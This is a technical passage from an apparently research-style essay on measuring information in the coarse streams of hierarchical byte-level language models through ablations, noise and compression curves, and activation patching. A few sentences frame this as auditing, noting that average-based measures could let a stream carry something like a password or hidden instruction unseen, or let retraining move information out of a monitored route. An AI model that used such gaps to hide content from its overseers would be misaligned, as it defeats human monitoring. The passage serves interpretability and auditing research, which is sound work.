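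An experiment that the team ran for another purpose gives better evidence that the decoder uses the stream. They adapted the trained model to new subjects by updating only the codebooks and the layers that choose among their entries, about 17 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 52.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.3% to 49.5% on the TriviaQA quiz questions. Because all other parameters were frozen, the whole improvement must have reached the output through the predicted concept vectors. But the training may have put information into the vectors that they did not originally carry, so the improvement isn't an estimate of how much information normally flows through them.

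The same team also trained two versions of a drafter, a small model that proposes several tokens at once for the main model to check. Both versions received the main model's internal states and had the same data, random seed and training budget, but only one also received a concept vector. The main model accepted 6.18 tokens per round from the version with the concept vector, about 4% more than the 5.93 it accepted from the other. This experiment is very close to the design for estimating conditional usable information, and its result suggests that the concept vector provides information that a small predictor cannot easily extract from the token states. However, the number of accepted tokens, like the number of correct answers, can't be converted directly into bits.

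Zhang's ablation of TurboMamba instead kept the global model and removed the local additions. Loss rose by between 0.416 and 0.437 nats per token in three training runs. More training data can't explain the full model's advantage, since the plain model processed about 7% more tokens per second. But the experiment doesn't measure how much either version depends on the global model. The additions might have made the coarse stream partly redundant, or more useful by giving the decoder a recent token to combine with it.

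### A design that would measure dependence

A convincing ablation would start with a trained model and a fixed set of texts, scored with the true preceding bytes at every step. The experimenter would measure the loss with the coarse stream intact, then replace the stream with zeros, its mean, vectors from other documents and an optimal constant, measuring the loss each time. Each replacement should cover every coarse vector the decoder can reach, and a second round should replace only the latest vector. If the four replacements raise the loss by very different amounts, spoofing accounts for much of the larger increases, and the optimal constant gives the most reliable figure for the trained decoder.

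The retrained baseline should be a copy of the local decoder that keeps its bypass but has no coarse stream. Its other inputs should stay frozen so that an encoder, for example, cannot learn to send more through the bypass. The original decoder needs the same amount of additional training, or the comparison will favour the copy. If the gap were small for this baseline but large for the optimal constant, it would mean that the decoder relies on the stream for information it could have obtained by other routes. An auditor could then use the stream to monitor the current model, but further training might move the same information into the bypass with little increase in loss. It is also useful to train a model from scratch without the global part, as Yu and colleagues did, to show what the architecture as a whole gains. This model should come in two sizes, one with the original decoder and one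 with matched computation.

The results should include the gap at each byte position as well as the total per patch. MEGABYTE's 5.5-bit gap per patch could fall mostly on the first byte, where the decoder has the least other information, or be spread evenly at about 0.7 bits for each of the eight bytes. If it falls mostly on the first byte, the stream may mainly help the decoder continue a word split by the patch boundary. If it is spread evenly, the stream still helps after the decoder has seen most of the patch, which suggests that it carries information beyond the spelling.

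The experimenter should also publish the largest rises for individual bytes, because an average rise of only 0.01 BPB could come from a ten-bit rise on one byte in a thousand.

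## How far can the coarse stream be noised or compressed before predictions suffer?

An experimenter can degrade the coarse stream in steps, letting it carry fewer and fewer bits, and measure the prediction loss at each step. Plotting the loss (the distortion) against the number of bits per patch that get through (the rate) gives a rate-distortion curve. Replacing the stream completely gives only one point on this curve, where the stream carries no information about the text. If the loss stays flat down to 50 bits per patch and then climbs, 50 bits were enough for those predictions, regardless of the vector's nominal capacity.

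The usual ways to limit the bits in the vector are adding random noise, rounding its numbers, and placing a small trained compressor between the global model and the local decoder. The experiments below used ordinary transformers and text autoencoders, so they are better evidence of how these methods behave than of what a coarse stream contains.

### How much gets through the noise

Suppose the experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every number in the coarse vector H, and the decoder reads only the noisy vector H + N. The information that gets through is

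I(H; H + N) = h(H + N) − h(N)

where h is differential entropy, the form of entropy for continuous variables. The second term follows from σ². The first depends on the unknown distribution of the coarse vectors, but a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variances and correlations. Using the Gaussian's value therefore gives an upper limit:

I(H; H + N) ≤ ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²)

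Here λᵢ is the variance of the coarse vectors along their i-th principal direction. The principal directions are perpendicular axes along which the vectors' components are uncorrelated. The ratio λᵢ/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio in that direction. The formula requires only variances, which can be estimated from a modest sample, so it avoids most of the difficulty of estimating mutual information directly. However, it gives only an upper bound.

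For a vector as wide as LOCAL64's, with equal variance in all 1,024 directions, the limits are as follows.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise relative to signal (standard deviations) | Most bits per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 3,409 |
| 1 | 1 | 512 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 7.35 |

Real vectors rarely vary equally in all directions, and this lowers the limit a lot. With noise of variance 1 in each direction, a total signal variance of 1,024 spread evenly over 1,024 directions gives a limit of 512 bits. The limit drops to about 50 bits if ten directions hold 1,000 of that variance and the rest is spread over the other 1,014. The overall noise level therefore doesn't determine the rate by itself, and experimenters should also publish the signal variance in each direction.

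Width matters for the same reason. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 in every direction, a vector of 128 numbers can carry about 9 bits and one of 1,024 numbers about 70. This would explain why the narrow latents in *AURORA-LM* failed much sooner under noise than the wide ones.

The limit also assumes that the decoder sees each vector through one draw of noise. In LOCAL64, one coarse vector conditions four bytes. If the code drew fresh noise for each byte, the decoder could average the four noisy copies and cut the noise variance to a quarter. At a nominal ratio of 1, the true limit would then be 1,189 bits instead of 512.

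### Why damage proves less than survival

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, at most 7.35 bits per patch can get through, so if the loss doesn't change at that noise level, 7.35 bits per patch are enough. This holds whatever the global model stored and however the decoder works. But in a model like LOCAL64, whose local attention reaches back about 32 patches, a single prediction could draw on about 235 bits from all those noisy vectors together.

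If predictions collapse at some noise level, it doesn't follow that the decoder needs more bits than that noise lets through. Suppose the vector stores one useful bit as +0.01 or −0.01 in a single direction, while the other 1,023 directions each have a variance of 1 and are irrelevant to the next patch. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lets through up to 3,400 bits about those other directions but at most 0.007 bits about the useful one. Predictions collapse, and someone reading the curve would wrongly conclude that the decoder needs more than 3,400 bits rather than one.

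Predictions can also collapse because the decoder wasn't trained on such noisy vectors. At a ratio of 0.01, the noisy vector varies about ten times as widely as those used in training, so much of the damage may be spoofing of the kind that Li and Janson measured. The experimenter can partly correct for this without losing information by multiplying the noisy vector's deviation from the mean by λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²) in each direction, which shrinks the noisiest directions back towards the mean. No processing after the noise can add information about H, so the limit still applies. Retraining the decoder on the noisy vectors is a more thorough remedy.

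Even a flat curve can mislead an auditor, because both the rate and the loss are averages. A stream that averages at most about seven bits per patch could send nearly eighty bits, about the size of a random twelve-character password, in one patch out of every eleven and nothing in the rest, if the vectors' lengths can vary enough. A final normalisation step like LOCAL64's makes this harder. The average loss can also hide damage to a few rare predictions.

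### Rounding and learned compressors

Rounding limits the number of bits sent for every text, not just on average. For example, keeping only the sign of each of a patch's 1,024 numbers limits that patch to 1,024 bits. Lower rates require an entropy coder, which gives shorter codes to more frequent values, so the rate is again an average.

Rounding along the vector's existing axes is wasteful, so a compressor can first learn better ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compressor that converts an internal vector into a longer list of ones and zeros, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the entropy of the list. Cho and colleagues trained one compressor for each layer and position they studied in Llama 3.2-1B, an ordinary transformer, on 262,144 texts.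 The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later and at a higher value in deeper layers. They interpret this as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, but it could also reflect a limit of the compressor.

Either way, these are the bits needed to rebuild the vector, and prediction may need far fewer. In another experiment, they gave the same kind of compressor the model's state at the end of prompts that asked for the sentiment of a film review. With more worked examples in the prompt, accuracy improved and the entropy of the state fell, so a state that takes fewer bits to describe can support better predictions.

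A compressor trained on the prediction itself avoids this mismatch. The standard design is the variational information bottleneck. An encoder reads the coarse vector h and outputs a mean and a variance for each number of a new vector z. The compressor draws z at random from that Gaussian distribution, and a decoder predicts the text y from z. Training minimises

average of −log q(y | z) + β · KL( q(z | h) ‖ r(z) )

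The first term is the distortion. The second compares the encoder's distribution for this h with a fixed reference r, usually a standard Gaussian. An encoder that ignores h can output r every time, which makes the second term zero. To send any information about h, the encoder has to move away from r, and β controls how large the penalty is for doing so.

The average KL penalty is an upper bound on the rate because it splits into two parts:

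average KL = I(H; Z) + KL( q(z) ‖ r(z) )

where q(z) is the distribution of z over all texts. The last term is never negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the information sent. The bound can be loose. Suppose the encoder sends one fair bit as a mean of +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The penalty is ½(1 + 0.09 − 1 − ln 0.09) = 1.25 nats, or 1.8 bits, for a message of one bit.

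Retraining the compressor at several values of β traces the curve. As β grows, the rate falls to zero and the loss approaches that of a decoder retrained without the stream. If the model has a bypass, the decoder should also receive L, everything that reaches it by other routes. The reference can depend on L too, in which case the penalty falls mainly on information that L does not predict. The penalty then bounds I(H; Z | L), which is closer to the quantity an auditor wants.

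Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, plotted loss against rate for vectors that somewhat resemble coarse ones. They trained a modified GPT-2 of 152 million parameters with "meta-tokens" added throughout the text. These attend to one another in an additional attention step and seem to store summaries of the preceding text. They then froze the model, attached a small bottleneck to the final state of the last meta-token, and trained the bottleneck to predict a requested item from a named list. At any given rate, the loss was lower when using the meta-token than when using the last ordinary token.

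Shah and colleagues used only 50 examples, which is far too few to support much. They trained on them for five passes at each of seven values of β, then measured both rate and loss on the same 50. Identifying one of 50 examples takes only log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so a bottleneck that sends six bits could identify the example and let the decoder recall its answer, without carrying any general information about lists. Because training was short, a worse curve may only reflect slower learning. They do prove that the best achievable curve with meta-tokens is never worse than the one without, because extra tokens widen the choice of encoders and decoders, but the proof does not quantify the benefit.

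### GPT-2 on two machines

Engineering work on splitting a transformer across two machines gives a much better curve. One machine runs the first layers and sends the internal vectors over a network to the other, which runs the rest, so sending fewer bits reduces the delay. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) splits GPT-2 Small this way. The model has twelve layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number.

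The compressor rounds each of the vector's 768 numbers to an integer. A small network also produces and sends a summary of 24 integers per token, which a second network uses to predict a mean and a variance for each number. An arithmetic coder then uses few bits for values that are likely under these predictions and many for unlikely ones. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the number of bits used for the summary and the vector.

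With the split after the third layer, 150 bits per token gave the same perplexity as the uncompressed model, with 98.8% fewer bits. That is about a fifth of a bit for each of the 768 numbers. Since predictions did not suffer, 150 bits are enough, which is the strong kind of result described above. But the number may depend on training. The objective allows the layers before the split to adapt to the penalty on bits, and a GPT-2 that has adapted may need fewer bits than an unmodified one.

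The 150 bits are also more than necessary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so naming a token takes at most 15.6 bits. Because the vectors at the split depend only on the tokens, the first machine could send the tokens instead, using a tenth of the bits, and the second could recompute the first three layers. That would defeat the purpose of the split, but it shows that most of the 150 bits go toward putting the information in a form that the later layers can use directly.

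Splitting the model later made things worse: each deeper split needed more bits for the same perplexity. At first sight this contradicts the data processing inequality, since later layers compute their vectors from earlier ones and cannot contain more information about the text. de Andrade and colleagues resolve this with usable information. A real compressor predicts the numbers with a limited family of distributions, and its rate can rise even when the information falls. They prove that, for fine rounding with step Δ, the best rate within such a family is at most

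½ log₂( (2πe)^K · |Σ| ) − log₂ Δ

for a vector of K numbers, where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, the product of the variances λᵢ, and the last term adds up over all K numbers. Doubling every number in a vector of 768 raises this bound by 768 bits if the step stays the same, although the vector says nothing new. In the transformers they tested, the determinant grew with depth, and so did the rate. In ResNet-34, an image network of a different design, both fell. The average correlation between the two was 0.96.

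They also offer a second cause, which is that a compressor trained on a finite sample predicts new vectors less reliably when the vectors are more complex. A measure of that complexity correlated with the rate at 0.97. Since both quantities rise with depth, the correlations don't show which cause matters more. But the second cause fits another of their findings. With the split after layer six, two more elaborate compressors needed 20% and 89% more bits than the simplest one for the same perplexity. So a poor curve can come from a compressor that is too flexible or from one that is too crude.

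The 150-bit figure can't be assumed to hold for a hierarchical model. In the split GPT-2, a vector crosses the split for every token, and the later layers can attend to all earlier vectors, so a name that appeared a thousand tokens ago can still be read from the vector at its own position. A basic MEGABYTE decoder has only the slices of the current coarse vector, which must already contain whatever the patch needs from the past. This could increase the number of bits needed.

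Other differences push it down. No information bypasses the split, so the 150 bits also have to cover the identity of the current token, which many local decoders receive directly. Nine of GPT-2's twelve layers come after the first split, while LOCAL64's decoder has two layers. A small decoder can do less processing, so it may need its information in a more explicit and less compact form.

### Noise on latents that hold several tokens

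In one experiment on vectors that each stand for several tokens, the noise-trained autoencoder of Shao and colleagues recovers over 99.9% of the tokens from 128 noisy numbers, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3. The Gaussian limit makes this result unsurprising. If each noisy number has a total variance of about one, which the training favours, the vector can carry up to 222 bits, while four tokens at 18 bits each need at most 72. The noise is substantial relative to the signal, but the vector still has about three times the capacity it needs.

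Reconstruction accuracy is a poor indicator of how well another model can predict the latents. Shao and colleagues varied the latent's width from 32 to 256 numbers. Reconstruction stayed accurate at every width, but a language model trained to predict the latents performed best at 128.

Noise does more harm when errors can build up. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2 to reason in sentence embeddings. The model predicts a vector for the next step of an argument, then uses it to predict the following one. It either passes the vector on directly or first decodes it into a sentence and encodes that sentence again. They added Gaussian noise with a probability of 50% while the model worked, and tested it on GSM8K school mathematics and CommonsenseQA everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy fell faster on the mathematics, where a small error can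 change a number. On both tests, the model withstood noise better when it decoded and re-encoded the vector at each step.

Decoding a vector to text and encoding it again removes any noise too small to change the sentence. Hierarchical byte models normally remove small noise in the same way, because after each patch the global model reads the bytes that the decoder wrote, not its own earlier output. Noise on their coarse streams should therefore build up less than in a chain of pure vectors. When the experimenter scores a fixed text, the true bytes replace any errors at every step. The sentence experiment also yields no information rate, because if half the vectors arrive without noise, the Gaussian limit does not apply to them and they can carry as much information as before.

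### Noise during training

Training with noise changes how a model stores information. Shao and colleagues trained their more robust autoencoder with noise, a light KL penalty, and 15% of the latent's numbers and 15% of the input tokens randomly dropped, which pushes the encoder to store the same facts redundantly. With the penalty alone, 71 of the latent's 128 numbers collapsed into pure noise, and the language model trained on these latents did worse than with no penalty. They fixed this by no longer rewarding reductions in the KL below half a nat per number, or about 92 bits for the whole latent.

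Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, varied the training noise more systematically. A diffusion generator like Cola2's produces the latents for a whole text at once, and a decoder converts them into tokens, so the model is not a patch hierarchy. The encoder, generator and decoder train together. The researchers add noise to the decoder's input during training, and the table shows how the strength of this noise affected the generated text. Mauve measures how closely the generated texts resemble real ones as a group, and the perplexity of the generated texts is computed with GPT-2 Large.

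| Standard deviation of training noise | Perplexity of generated text | Mauve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 289 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 0.4 |
| Real text | 25.7 | 100 |

Up to a point, more noise gave much better text, but at a noise level of 4 the system broke down and produced repetitive text, to which GPT-2 Large assigns high probability. Meshchaninov and colleagues give several reasons for the improvement. Noise makes the decoder tolerant of the generator's errors and discourages the encoder from filling spare dimensions with random variation. It also stops the variance of the latents from shrinking towards zero, which otherwise happens because small latents are easy for the generator to match. With noise added, the encoder has to make the signal larger so that the decoder can distinguish it from the noise.

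An encoder trained with noise may cancel much of an increase in σ² by raising λᵢ, because the Gaussian limit depends on λᵢ/σ². To set a rate by training with noise, the experimenter therefore has to fix the scale of the vectors or measure their variances again after training.

Noise experiments measure different things depending on which parts of the model are trained with the noise. Adding noise to a finished model measures how much its existing decoder tolerates. Freezing the global model and retraining only the decoder on noisy vectors shows how many bits of the existing stream are enough, which is the question here. Retraining the whole model shows how few bits the architecture could work with, but the retrained global model may send quite different content from the one an auditor has to monitor.

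### Fewer vectors instead of fewer bits

A coarse stream compresses text mainly along the sequence, using one vector for several bytes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, tested how much of an ordinary model's computation could run on such a shortened sequence. They used a flat byte transformer with one billion parameters and 28 layers, which normally processes every byte at every layer. Without retraining it, they made a group of its layers work on pooled states.

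A smaller byte model marks the hard-to-predict bytes in the prompt, and each of these starts a new span, about four bytes long on average. The method averages the byte states in each span into one vector and runs the chosen layers on the sequence of averages. It then adds the change those layers made to each average to the original byte states. Each byte gets the change from the latest span that has already ended, so it receives no information from later bytes. The arrangement is close to BLT's, with a temporary global model inside a flat one.

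Running layers 21 to 27 on pooled states left performance close to that of the intact model on spelling tests, general knowledge tests and questions about images. Pooling early layers severely reduced performance, which began to recover only when the group of pooled layers started around layer 17. In a subword model of the same size, pooling caused substantial losses almost wherever it was applied.

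Deeper layers tolerate compression better in this experiment, whereas deeper vectors were harder to compress in the split GPT-2. This may be because the two experiments compress different things. A deep vector may take many bits to code and still receive much the same update as its neighbours, in which case one update per span is enough.

The comparison with the subword model is not entirely fair. Both models pooled about four units, but that is about four bytes for the byte model and four tokens, or perhaps sixteen bytes, for the subword model, so each subword average covers several words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tolerance is a property of the byte model and not of pooling in general. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of unit from the effect of the length of text, because a subword model pooled over the same number of bytes would barely be pooled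 at all.

The byte model's tolerance is weak evidence of how many bits a coarse stream needs, because the original byte states bypass the pooled layers unchanged and at the model's full width. The pooling also applies only to the prompt, while every byte of the answer goes through all the layers at full resolution. A useful control would skip layers 21 to 27 at the prompt positions. If performance held up as well as it does with pooling, that would mean those layers were doing little for the prompt and the pooled vectors needed to carry little information.

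## Does swapping the coarse vector between two inputs carry the prediction with it?

Noise and compression can show how many bits of the coarse stream are enough for the decoder, but not what information those bits carry. Activation patching can test for a particular fact. An experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ only in that fact, copies the coarse vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes to match. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run in an ordinary transformer as one where supplied vectors replace those the model computed at chosen places, and the computation continues from there.

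### The swap and its score

Suppose text A mentions early on that Ann lives in Paris, and text B is identical except that the city is Milan. Both continue with a thousand bytes on another subject and end with "Ann took the train home to ", so the next byte should be "P" after A and "M" after B. The experimenter runs the model on A and saves the coarse vector that the decoder reads for the final patch. The experimenter then runs the model on B twice, first unchanged and then with A's saved vector in place of B's own.

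The following ratio puts the result on a scale from B's prediction to A's:

effect = (patched − B) / (A − B)

Each term is the same measurement, such as the probability of "P", taken in one of the three runs. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the measurement, and an effect of 1 means it moved the measurement all the way to A's value. The effect can also fall outside this range. For example, it is negative if the swap moves the measurement away from A's value.

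The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Probability of "P" | Probability of "M" | log₂ of their ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Text B | 0.05 | 0.80 | −4 |
| Text B with A's coarse vector | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |

Measured by the log ratio, the effect is (1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 0.63. It is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, when measured by the probability of "P" alone, and 0.75 when measured by the logarithm of that probability. It is 1 if we count only which of the two bytes is more likely. All four figures describe the same run, so the experimenter should choose the measure beforehand.

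The log ratio is a good choice because it compares the two answers directly, but it doesn't measure their combined probability. "P" and "M" together have a probability of 0.85 in the ordinary runs and only 0.60 in the patched one. The lost 0.25 went to bytes that fit neither text, which suggests that the swap partly disrupted the decoder.

If the model hardly distinguishes the two texts, the denominator A − B is close to zero and the ratio means little. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses the same ratio with accuracy as the measurement, and keeps only examples the model answers correctly before any intervention. This helps keep the denominator large, but the result then applies only to those examples.

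The experiment also needs two controls. Copying B's own vector into B's run (a self-swap) must leave the prediction exactly the same, or the copying code is faulty. Copying in a vector from an unrelated text shows how much any foreign vector disturbs the prediction. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a protocol for vision-language models that includes both controls and reports the effect of the real swap minus the effect of the self-swap.

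### When the effect must equal 1

In the basic form of MEGABYTE and in the Block Transformer, the decoder reads only the coarse vector and the earlier part of the current patch. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) describes another hierarchical model whose decoder has only these two inputs. The patched run uses A's coarse vector, and the bytes of the current patch are the same in both texts. The decoder therefore has the same inputs as in A's run and must make the same prediction, so the effect is 1 on any measurement, whatever the model learned.

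Any other result, beyond tiny rounding differences, points to a mistake in the setup or a route that the experimenter overlooked. One easy mistake is to copy the vector for the wrong patch, because these models shift their patch vectors by one place. Another is to copy only one slice in MEGABYTE, where the decoder at position 3 of a patch reads the slices for positions 0 to 3.

If such a model favours "P" after one text and "M" after the other in the ordinary runs, although the local bytes are identical, Ann's city must have passed through the coarse stream. A swap effect of 1 is no evidence about the city, because it would be 1 for any fact that changes the prediction.

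LOCAL64 has a bypass, but it reaches back only 127 bytes, so a similar check is possible. If the last 127 bytes are the same in A and B, swapping all the coarse vectors in that range gives the decoder the same inputs as in A's run, so the effect must again be 1. Swapping only the latest vector may give a smaller effect, and since the raw bytes are identical, the difference must come from the older coarse vectors.

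The experimenter can also move the sentence about Ann's home closer to the end of the text. Once it falls within the last 127 bytes, the decoder can read "Milan" directly from the raw bytes, even when every coarse vector comes from the text about Paris. Repeating the swap with the sentence 1,000, 100 and 20 bytes from the end would show at what distance this bypass begins to affect the prediction.

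In models with wider bypasses, the bypass may carry information about the city from the original sentence, so its contents can differ between the two inputs even when the local bytes are identical. If the effect is still below 1 after the experimenter swaps every coarse vector the decoder reads (and, in NCP-ArchPreview, the concept module's other connections), another route must be carrying some of the difference.

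In the multi-stage models of Egli and colleagues, a swap at the input to the local stage has to give 1, but a swap at the output of the top stage might not, because the middle stage still has B's bytes.

### Why the effects of two routes need not add up

An effect of 0.63 means "63% through the coarse stream and 37% through the bypass" only if the two routes contribute independently on the chosen scale. If both the coarse vector and the bypass carry Ann's city, for example, one decoder might write "P" when either of them indicates Paris, and another only when both do.

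| What the decoder receives | Effect if either is enough | Effect if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A's coarse vector, B's bypass | 1 | 0 |
| B's coarse vector, A's bypass | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 |

The bypass may still carry information when the effect is 1 with the first decoder, and the coarse stream may still be relevant when the effect is 0 with the second.

Running the swap in both directions distinguishes the two cases. Copying A's coarse vector into B's run gives the first row of the table, and copying B's into A's run gives the second. The first decoder switches from "M" to "P" in the first experiment but keeps writing "P" in the second, so A's coarse vector is sufficient for the answer but not necessary. The second decoder changes its answer only in the second experiment, so for that decoder the vector is necessary but not sufficient. A real decoder will usually fall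 somewhere between the two, and reporting only one direction could make it seem to depend on the coarse stream much more or much less than it does.

### Keeping the two runs comparable

Paris and Milan both have five letters, so a model with fixed patches divides the text after them at the same points. Replacing "Milan" with "Rome" would move every later byte one place earlier, and the two coarse vectors would summarise text up to different points.

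When the boundaries depend on the text, giving two inputs the same length does not guarantee that their patches line up. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a standard H-Net splitting "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and putting "the" in the same patch as "ecking". Hwang and colleagues describe these boundaries as dependent on both content and context, so changing the city near the start could move a boundary in the shared sentence at the end.

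BLT's uncertainty-based boundaries raise the same problem. Pagnoni and colleagues found that repetitive text lowers the uncertainty and produces longer and longer patches, so in their main 8-billion-parameter model they clear the uncertainty-estimating network's context at every newline. For that model, starting the shared text on a new line should keep nearly all its boundaries the same in both runs. For other models, the experimenter can discard pairs whose boundaries differ, or impose A's boundaries on B, though that layout may be unlike those the model was trained on.

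The effect of a swap also depends on where in the global model it is made. The final output for a patch goes only to the decoder, so swapping it affects the predictions for that patch and, in LOCAL64, later bytes within reach of the local attention. A vector at an inner layer also influences later patches, because their positions attend to it in the layers above. Swapping the vector of the patch that names Ann's city at an inner layer could therefore change a prediction a thousand bytes later, but swapping it at the output could hardly do so.

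The inner layer must also be early enough. *MicroLens* (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it, an ordinary transformer, for Russia's capital and replaced the state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when the swap was made at layers up to 21. From layer 22 it answered "Moscow", because information about the country had already reached later positions. An experimenter who tried only layer 25 would have wrongly concluded that this position did not matter.

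Free generation also makes a swap's effect harder to interpret, because the global model reads the bytes that the decoder writes. If a swap leads the decoder to write "P", the rest of "Paris" may follow from that letter, and the next coarse vectors will reflect the new word. The swap may therefore have directly caused only the first byte of a changed answer. Its effect can instead fade at the next patch, when the global model computes a new vector from B's text, where Ann lives in Milan.

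*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) copied the outputs of 16 attention heads that set the language of the answer in a vision-language model. Copying them at every generated token, instead of only the first, raised the success rate from 90.7% to 95.3% on one task and from 78.4% to 87.6% on another.

The cleanest procedure is to supply the same continuation in all three runs and score each byte. If an answer spans several patches, the experimenter swaps the vector at each patch, taking the replacements from A's text followed by that same continuation. NCP-ArchPreview may need extra care because, as the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* reports, its concept module receives its own earlier predictions at inference. A swapped concept could therefore alter later concepts even if the tokens stay the same.

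### One bit in a thousand bytes

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-byte assessment of a loan application and chooses between "approved" and "refused" exactly once. The coarse stream can supply at most one bit about a choice between two outcomes, and averaged over the whole text this is

1 bit / 1,000 bytes = 0.001 BPB

A decoder that lost the coarse stream and gave each outcome a probability of one half would write the wrong decision half the time, but its average loss would hardly change. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gap between LOCAL64 and its token twin (0.0453 to 0.0506 BPB) is five times as wide as this change.

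A model with lower average loss can also be worse at a specific task. LOCAL64 has a worse BPB than the token model, but after equal fine-tuning it scored 53.7% on CharBench, a test of character manipulation, while the token model scored 40.0%. The token model did better on a test of factual recall, with 16.5% against 7.0%. In the second training stage of NCP-ArchPreview, training loss fell across three successive configurations, but performance on downstream tasks also fell, perhaps because the training data did not match the tasks.

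Wang and colleagues found that in ordinary byte transformers, many bytes have almost no loss, while large losses concentrate near the boundaries of word-like units. An unpredictable adjective can therefore contribute more to the average loss than a decision that matters to an auditor.

Patching avoids this averaging because the experimenter chooses which bytes to score. An auditor should build pairs of texts that differ only in the content of concern, such as a password or a hidden instruction. A successful swap of Ann's city is little evidence about whether the coarse vector carries either of those. The pairs have to be closely matched, because a coarse vector carries over everything that differs between the texts. If text A is also more formal than text B, part of the effect may come from the formality.

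The number of pairs also matters because a fact may travel through the coarse stream in some wordings and through the bypass in others. Running the same pair a hundred times with random sampling measures the result for that pair more precisely, but doesn't show how much the result varies between pairs.

### Latent reasoning and rhymes

No published experiment appears to have swapped coarse vectors between inputs in a hierarchical language model. The closest work on such models removes vectors, changes patch boundaries or retrains parts of the network. The experiment is feasible because Maliyawala and Lisal have released checkpoints for LOCAL64, and the Intern-NCP team has done the same for NCP-ArchPreview. For now, the best evidence comes from other kinds of model.

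Liang and Pan studied CODI, a method that trains a model to do intermediate reasoning steps in vectors instead of words. Their model is a small three-layer transformer that reads the input, computes six latent vectors one after another, and then writes the answer. This resembles a global model passing vectors to a decoder. The answer position can also attend directly to the input, bypassing the latent vectors.

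The task is a short calculation on three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃:

s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1, answer = s₂ · x₃ + 1

Both steps keep only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 66 − 50 = 16. Liang and Pan built pairs of prompts with the same x₃ but different values of s₂. This closely resembles the design that keeps the local bytes the same and changes the earlier context. They then copied the internal state at one position from the donor prompt into the run on the other prompt.

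In a separate experiment, they blocked the answer position from reading any of the latents or the markers around them, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time. The table compares the two results.

| Position | Answer changed to the donor's after a swap | Accuracy when only this position was readable |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latents | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
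| Latent 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the vector clearly transfers the intermediate result. At the first latent, the prediction changed in 97.5% of cases, and in 80.1% it changed to the donor's answer. The other changed predictions, 17.4% of cases, were a third answer, which is better evidence of disruption than of transfer. Counting only changed answers would therefore overstate how reliably the vector transmits s₂.

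Swapping the marker before the latents has the largest effect, although the answer position can get almost no information from it directly. Its influence must pass through the latents that the model computes afterwards, much as a swap at an inner layer of a global model would spread to later patches. Latent 5 alone holds enough information about s₂ to support 47% accuracy, but swapping it does almost nothing, probably because the earlier latents still supply the original value. If a decoder reads many coarse vectors, as LOCAL64's does, swapping them one at a time could likewise miss a fact they share.

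The last input, x₃, reaches the answer through the bypass. Liang and Pan changed x₃ so that the model gave the wrong answer, then restored internal states from the correct run. Restoring the latents recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. When they changed x₂ instead, restoring the first latent recovered about 80%. The model is tiny and s₂ has only 50 possible values, or less than six bits, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to text. But the experiment shows that patching can detect when two inputs to the same calculation take different routes.

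Latent vectors in larger models can have hardly any influence on the answer. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tests vision-language models that process a series of latent positions before answering a question about an image. The experimenters swapped the states at these positions between examples, at an early, a middle and a late layer. On V*, a visual question-answering test, the swaps did not substantially change accuracy or lead the models to give the answer from the example that supplied the states. The models still had the original image and question, so they could apparently answer without relying on the latents.

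In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planning in ordinary transformers that complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". They replaced the internal state at one position with the state from a prompt that ended in "fear", and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear". One position they tested was the newline between the two lines. The state there is like a coarse vector because it precedes the text it might help to plan, and the model can bypass it by attending directly to the rhyme word.

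Of 14 models from three families, only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly to a swap at the newline. The new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of its completions, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded to a swap at the newline, although probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state there. Both models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself.

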